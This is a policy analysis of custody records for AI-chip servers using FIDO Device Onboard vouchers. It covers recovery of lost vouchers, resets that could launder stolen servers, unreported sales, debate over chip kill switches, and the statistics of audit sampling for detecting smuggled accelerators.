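Suppose reseller R delivers 64 servers to buyer A and this time sells them to nobody else, but never signs over the vouchers. A then has about $17.9 million worth of servers that it cannot onboard.

R may have a good reason to withhold the vouchers. If A has not paid, keeping them gives R some security for the debt. If A stole the servers, R is plainly right to keep the vouchers. But R may also have gone bankrupt after delivery, leaving an insolvency administrator who cannot find R's private key or does not know what it is for.

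The *Reseller Enablement Guide* for Secure Device Onboard, FDO's predecessor, makes each company in the supply chain responsible for extending vouchers to the next owner, but neither protocol can force a company to do so. Buyers of network equipment face a similar problem. Zyxel's *Why can’t I register my device in Nebula?* advises a buyer with a locked device to ask its current owner to switch off the lock or remove the device from the owner's account, which is little help if the owner is bankrupt or wants more money.

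If the servers lose their value evenly over four years, each idle month costs A about $370,000. To avoid that loss, A might reasonably give up on FDO and configure the servers by hand, which would leave an honest purchase out of the record. A custody scheme therefore needs remedies that take days rather than months.

### Copies, new entries, returns and resets

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard PS v2.0* (2026) describes two ways to restore a voucher: extending it backwards to an earlier holder, or resetting the device. If the maker keeps vouchers on its own server, buyers can also get a missing one there.

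| Remedy | Who can perform it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the same voucher | Anyone who kept the file | The buyer's key is already in the last entry, and the device still has the matching credentials |
| New entry from the maker | The maker | The device has never replaced its factory credentials |
| Extension backwards | The current owner, then an earlier holder | The owner has the voucher and its private key |
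| Reset with new credentials | Someone with the device and the factory tools | The hardware allows a reset |

In the simplest case, R signed the vouchers over to A but the email never arrived, and R or anyone else with the files can send them again. But a copy that ends with R's key is no use to A.

In that case server builder S, which created these vouchers, could use its original files to sign the servers over to A directly. This would deliberately create a fork, because R's vouchers would keep working until A onboarded the servers. S would also have to decide whether A was entitled to the servers, and a builder's support staff cannot settle a payment dispute. S should act only with the consent of R or its administrator, or under a court order.

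OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, is a precedent for letting a chip's maker approve a transfer. According to documentation published by Open Se Cura, either the chip's creator or its previous owner can endorse a new owner's key, depending on the transfer model. A custody scheme for AI chips could normally require the previous owner's signature and accept the maker's only when the previous owner could not or would not sign.

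Extending a voucher backwards is mainly useful for returns. It needs no special hardware, and it doesn't change the device's credentials, so it works for devices that allow few or no resets. But A cannot extend a voucher that R never gave it.

Some large companies will not be able to use it either. Version 2.0 lets an owner use a certificate authority's key as its owner key, so that an outside firm can look after the key. The FIDO Alliance does not allow anyone to extend a voucher that ends with such a key. To return or resell the device, the company would have to onboard it through a delegate and use the replacement voucher, or have someone reset the device.

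### Lost files and lost keys

The FIDO Device Onboard project's older guidance describes the voucher as a "ticket" for taking ownership. Before the first installation, a lost voucher is easy to replace, because the seller and the maker probably have copies.

After installation, operator O may have the only copy of the replacement voucher. The maker cannot recreate it, because it depends on an HMAC that the device computed during onboarding. If O loses its copy, it can keep using the server and may not notice the loss until it tries to sell the server, perhaps three years later. The registry could keep the voucher from being lost by storing a copy of each replacement voucher when O files the link to the old one.

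A lost private key is harder to deal with. Without it, O cannot onboard a new server directly or sign the server's voucher back to R. R could truncate the voucher and sign it over to a different key supplied by O, including the signed explanation that the registry should require for any truncation.

Delegation is another remedy if O signed delegate certificates before losing the key. Its sites can still use those certificates, because the device needs only O's public key to check them. Until the certificates expire, a site with permission to replace credentials could onboard the server and create a new voucher under a new key.

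Whatever the remedy, the registry should suspend the lost key at once, because O may believe it deleted the key when an employee actually took it.

### How a reset could launder a stolen server

As a last resort, someone can reset the server and repeat the factory set-up. The FIDO Alliance does not prescribe a method for this, as it depends on the hardware. Some devices can erase their old credentials, while others can keep adding new ones that supersede the old until the memory is full.

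A thief could use the same procedure. Suppose he takes a server from A's loading dock and pays a repairer to reset it. The repairer signs the new voucher over to an honest buyer, and the server onboards normally. A can't test the old voucher without the server, so the theft may never be discovered unless the buyer looks up the device key.

A custody scheme could require repairers to follow these steps:

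1. The repairer asks the server to sign a fresh challenge, and sends the response and device certificate to the registry.
2. The registry notifies the recorded holder and gives it 14 days to object.
3. If the holder agrees, the registry authorises a reset for that device key. If the holder objects, the repairer keeps the server until the police or a court has dealt with the claim.
4. After the reset, the repairer files the new voucher and the link statement.

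The registry should not treat a holder's silence as consent, because a thief could then choose servers that had belonged to closed companies. It should instead ask for an administrator's consent or a court order.

A corrupt repairer would ignore these steps, so makers should also build servers that refuse a reset without a signed authorisation. If the hardware keeps its old credentials when new ones are added, the maker could let inspectors see how much of the credential memory is in use, because an extra set would reveal an unrecorded reset.

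The power to reissue a record also needs limits. Arianee's *Recover Digital Passport*, a guide to digital ownership records for branded goods, describes how a brand can reclaim a record after a proven theft or loss, a return, or the owner's loss of the record itself. The brand can do this only for a limited period. A similar limit would protect an accelerator's later buyers from old claims, although a regulator might want an exception for smuggled chips.

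### Escrow and court orders

R and A could avoid most disputes by using an escrow agent, such as a bank. R would sign the entries on the day of the sale and leave the vouchers with the agent, which would release them when A paid. It would not matter if R later went bankrupt or changed its mind, because R would already have signed. The registry would list the entries as pending so that R could not sign the servers over to anyone else. If A did not pay, the agent would return the vouchers and the registry would cancel the entries.

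This gives R less security than R might expect, because A may be able to run the servers without FDO. R should use the vouchers in addition to ordinary credit checks.

Without escrow, A could ask a court to order R to sign. If R refused or had lost its key, the court could order S to reissue the vouchers or allow a reset. The order should list the servers' device keys, and the new entry should include the case number so that an auditor would not mistake it for fraud.

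A court in one country may have no authority over a maker in another, and a court order would not necessarily replace an export licence. If the US government had licensed a sale to R but not to A, reissuing the vouchers could give A working chips that R had no right to transfer. The registry should check the licence before it accepts the new entry.

### Sales that nobody reports

Suppose O sells its eight-accelerator server to P, a company that could not obtain a licence. P pays, a lorry collects the server, and O gives P the administrator's password. Neither company contacts the registry.

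O's voucher is unchanged by the sale, and nothing in it shows that another entry is due. If an auditor asks, O can still sign a random number with its owner key. O could do the same if the server were still in O's data centre, so the signature doesn't show the auditor where the server is.

P does not need the voucher either. FDO is normally dormant after onboarding, and P can manage the server with ordinary tools. FDO does not require even a new server to stop working when onboarding fails, so P might be able to install an operating system by hand, depending on the maker's design. P could also move the accelerators into servers that have never used FDO, because an accelerator needs power, a host and suitable drivers, but no voucher.

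Makers of some consumer devices have more control over stolen units. Swann's *Error*, a support page about a home-security device, warns that units reported stolen get neither warranty cover nor access to the company's cloud platform. A doorbell that relies on its maker's cloud loses much of its value without that access, but an accelerator can run for years in a data centre that never contacts the chip's maker.

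### Making silence costly

To discourage unreported sales, a custody scheme has to give O or P something to lose.

| Measure | What silence costs | How a smuggler could respond | Burden on honest owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty and firmware support | Repairs and updates | Buy spares and obtain firmware from another customer | Small, if transfers are easy to report |
| Periodic reporting | The seller has to keep signing false reports | Lie, or relay challenges to the sold chips | Staff time every quarter |
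| Physical inspection | A risk of discovery | Install substitutes, or move chips back before a visit | Visits and some disruption |
| Renewable operating licence | The chip eventually stops | Have the seller keep renewing it, or break the mechanism | A risk of wrongful shutdown |

Warranty and firmware support would be the easiest to start with. The maker would serve only the company listed as the holder in the registry, and could put the warranty terms in the voucher's extra field. If anyone else made a claim, the maker would learn of an unreported sale.

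But a warranty is worth much less than a smuggler's profit. If P will pay $100,000 above the normal price for a server, losing a $20,000 warranty will not stop the sale. The measure would mostly encourage honest companies to keep their records up to date. Makers should keep supplying security fixes to everyone, because an unpatched server puts its users' data at risk, including users who know nothing about the sale.

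Periodic reporting makes the deception harder to keep up. Every quarter, O would sign a list of its accelerators and attach each one's answer to a fresh challenge. To hide the sale, O would have to sign a false report four times a year and get P to relay the answers. Each report would give prosecutors another false signed statement, and each relay would give them more evidence connecting the two companies. Honest operators could automate most of the work.

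Inspection depends less on the holder's honesty, but it needs people who can travel to data centres and recognise the equipment.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

An operating licence would take away P's ability to use an unreported chip indefinitely. One possible design would work as follows:

1. The maker builds the licensing body's public key into the accelerator, along with a counter that falls as the chip does work.
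2. When the counter is low, the accelerator signs a request containing a new random number.
3. The holder sends the request to the licensing body, which checks the registry.
4. The body signs a licence for that chip and that random number. The accelerator verifies it and refills the counter.
5. If the counter reaches zero, the accelerator slows down or stops.

FDO provides none of this. The licence would not reveal every unreported sale, because O could keep renewing it on P's behalf. That arrangement would make P dependent on O for as long as P used the chip, and inspectors could exploit this by visiting O.

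In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objected to such controls. It said that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

Wrongful shutdown is the most obvious danger. Nvidia pointed out that medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its GPUs. In data centres, one million accelerators that renewed every 90 days would make about 4 million requests a year. Wrongly refusing one request in 100,000 would affect about 40 chips a year, and a single stopped accelerator can interrupt a job that uses thousands.

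A regulator could limit the licences to export-controlled data-centre chips, warn owners weeks before a licence expires, and make an expired chip slow down before it stops. These are good safeguards, but each extra week of operation would help smugglers as well as honest owners.

Nvidia also argued that kill switches create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." The design above has no command that turns a chip off, so an attacker would have to block renewals until the counters ran out. Having several independent licensing bodies could make blocking renewals harder. Someone who stole a licensing body's private key could still keep smuggled chips running, and a flaw in the hardware might be impossible to patch.

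Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. This US encryption chip, introduced in 1993, gave the government a way to read protected communications. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) summarises the company's argument that Clipper allowed tampering and undermined confidence in US devices. The comparison is only partly fair, because an operating licence needs no access to a customer's data. But researchers found fundamental flaws in Clipper, and smugglers would have a strong incentive to look for flaws in a licence counter.

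The third objection is that customers would not trust the chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives the week before its statement over possible "tracking and positioning" features in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied having any such features. A chip with an openly declared expiry date would presumably worry customers more. Publishing the design and letting outside laboratories test it could show that the chip contained nothing beyond the expiry mechanism. To reassure a country that feared the United States might refuse renewals during a trade dispute, the United States would also have to accept binding limits on when it could refuse.

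Supporters of chip tracking have mostly distanced themselves from kill switches. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies to Nvidia that the bill explicitly forbids requiring backdoors, kill switches or spyware. This is a good answer to Nvidia's objection, but the ban would also make it hard to require an operating licence under the bill, because a chip that stops working when it lacks official approval has, for most purposes, a kill switch.

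Nvidia's position on software has changed more. In 2025 it defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", and said it supported monitoring with the user's knowledge and consent. Its Fleet Intelligence requirement of November 2026 takes that choice away from specialist cloud companies outside the United States, although monitoring a chip is very different from disabling it. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed even tracking in March 2026.

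Given these objections, regulators should try compulsory reporting and inspections first. Operating licences might be justified later for exports that a government would otherwise prohibit, because the buyer could then get a restricted chip instead of none.

### Comparing the totals

An audit should begin with the records, because comparing them is much cheaper than visiting data centres. Suppose chipmaker M has made 100,000 accelerators of one model and sold 96,000. Operators have onboarded 90,000, and recyclers have scrapped 1,000 of those.

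| Comparison | Number expected | Number reported | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made minus sold | 4,000 in M's warehouse | 3,900 | 100 |
| Sold minus onboarded | 6,000 still in boxes or awaiting installation | 5,200 | 800 |
| Onboarded minus scrapped | 89,000 with operators | 89,000 | 0 |

The auditor should match individual device keys as well as totals. If operators had lost 500 accelerators and counted another 500 twice, the totals would still agree. Counting keys also ensures that an accelerator onboarded several times is counted only once. The auditor has to get the number onboarded from operators' reports, not from rendezvous servers.

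The 900 unexplained accelerators were not necessarily smuggled. M may have miscounted its stock, and some operators may have installed servers without FDO. The auditor now knows the device key and last recorded holder of each one, and can ask those companies for an explanation.

The 89,000 accelerators that appear to be in order need a different test, because an operator that has secretly sold a chip can keep reporting the chip and the totals will still match.

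### Checking 300 accelerators

Suppose 1% of the 89,000 listed accelerators, or 890, are missing. An inspector picks 300 at random and checks each one in person. The chance that any one check finds the chip present is 99%, so the chance of finding at least one missing is:

```
1 − 0.99^300 = 1 − 0.049 = 0.951, or about 95%
```

This calculation treats the checks as independent. Since the inspector would not check the same chip twice, the true probability is very slightly higher. It depends heavily on the proportion missing but hardly at all on the length of the list, so 300 checks would work about as well for a list of 880,000.

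| Share of listed chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 2% | 99.8% | 149 |

If all 300 sampled accelerators are present, the auditor can be fairly confident that less than about 1% of the total are missing. Several hundred could still have been smuggled. The new US rule on remote access applies above the computing power of roughly 750 H100s, so the auditor could find nothing missing even if enough chips had been smuggled to exceed that threshold.

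The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The list includes every accelerator that the audit is supposed to cover.
- The inspector chooses at random, and holders do not learn the choice in time to move chips.
- Every check is conclusive, so a missing chip never passes as present.
- The inspector counts a refusal or an unexplained absence as a missing chip.

Choosing accelerators individually could mean visiting hundreds of servers at many sites. Checking all eight accelerators in each of 38 servers (304 checks) would mean visiting fewer servers, but it would be less likely to find a missing accelerator because a smuggler would often sell whole servers. If the 890 missing accelerators came from about 111 complete servers, checking 38 servers would find a missing one only about 32% of the time. The inspector should check one accelerator in each of 300 servers or accept weaker evidence.

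Inspectors can also concentrate on companies they suspect. If all 890 missing accelerators belonged to one operator with 5,000 on its list, 16 random checks there would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. A sensible programme would make a few checks at every large operator and use the remaining visits where the records or a tip suggested a problem. It would have to report the results of those targeted visits separately, because the 95% figure applies only to a random sample of the whole list.

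### Incomplete lists and substitute hardware

An incomplete list can make the sample worthless. Suppose M made 102,000 accelerators, left 2,000 off its list, and sold them to a smuggler. If every listed accelerator is where it should be, inspectors will find nothing wrong whether they check 300 or 89,000.

To find the 2,000 extra chips, an auditor would have to look at M's suppliers. If each accelerator used eight stacks of memory, for example, the extra chips would have needed 16,000 stacks. The memory maker's invoices might expose the extra chips, unless M could plausibly claim that the stacks were spares or had failed in testing. Auditors should also visit data centres and look for accelerators that are not on any list, starting with sites that use more electricity than their reported equipment would need.

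Substitute hardware also makes sampling less effective. If a smuggler replaces the missing accelerators with dummies and half the dummies fool the inspector, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%, the same as if only 0.5% were missing. If nine in ten dummies pass, it falls to 26%, and if all of them pass, it is zero.

An inspector who only reads labels might well be fooled that often, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. Inspectors would expose ordinary dummies by cutting the server off from outside networks and asking each accelerator to sign a fresh challenge. With 300 checks to make, they would be better off running this test properly at every check than doubling the number of visits and trusting the labels.
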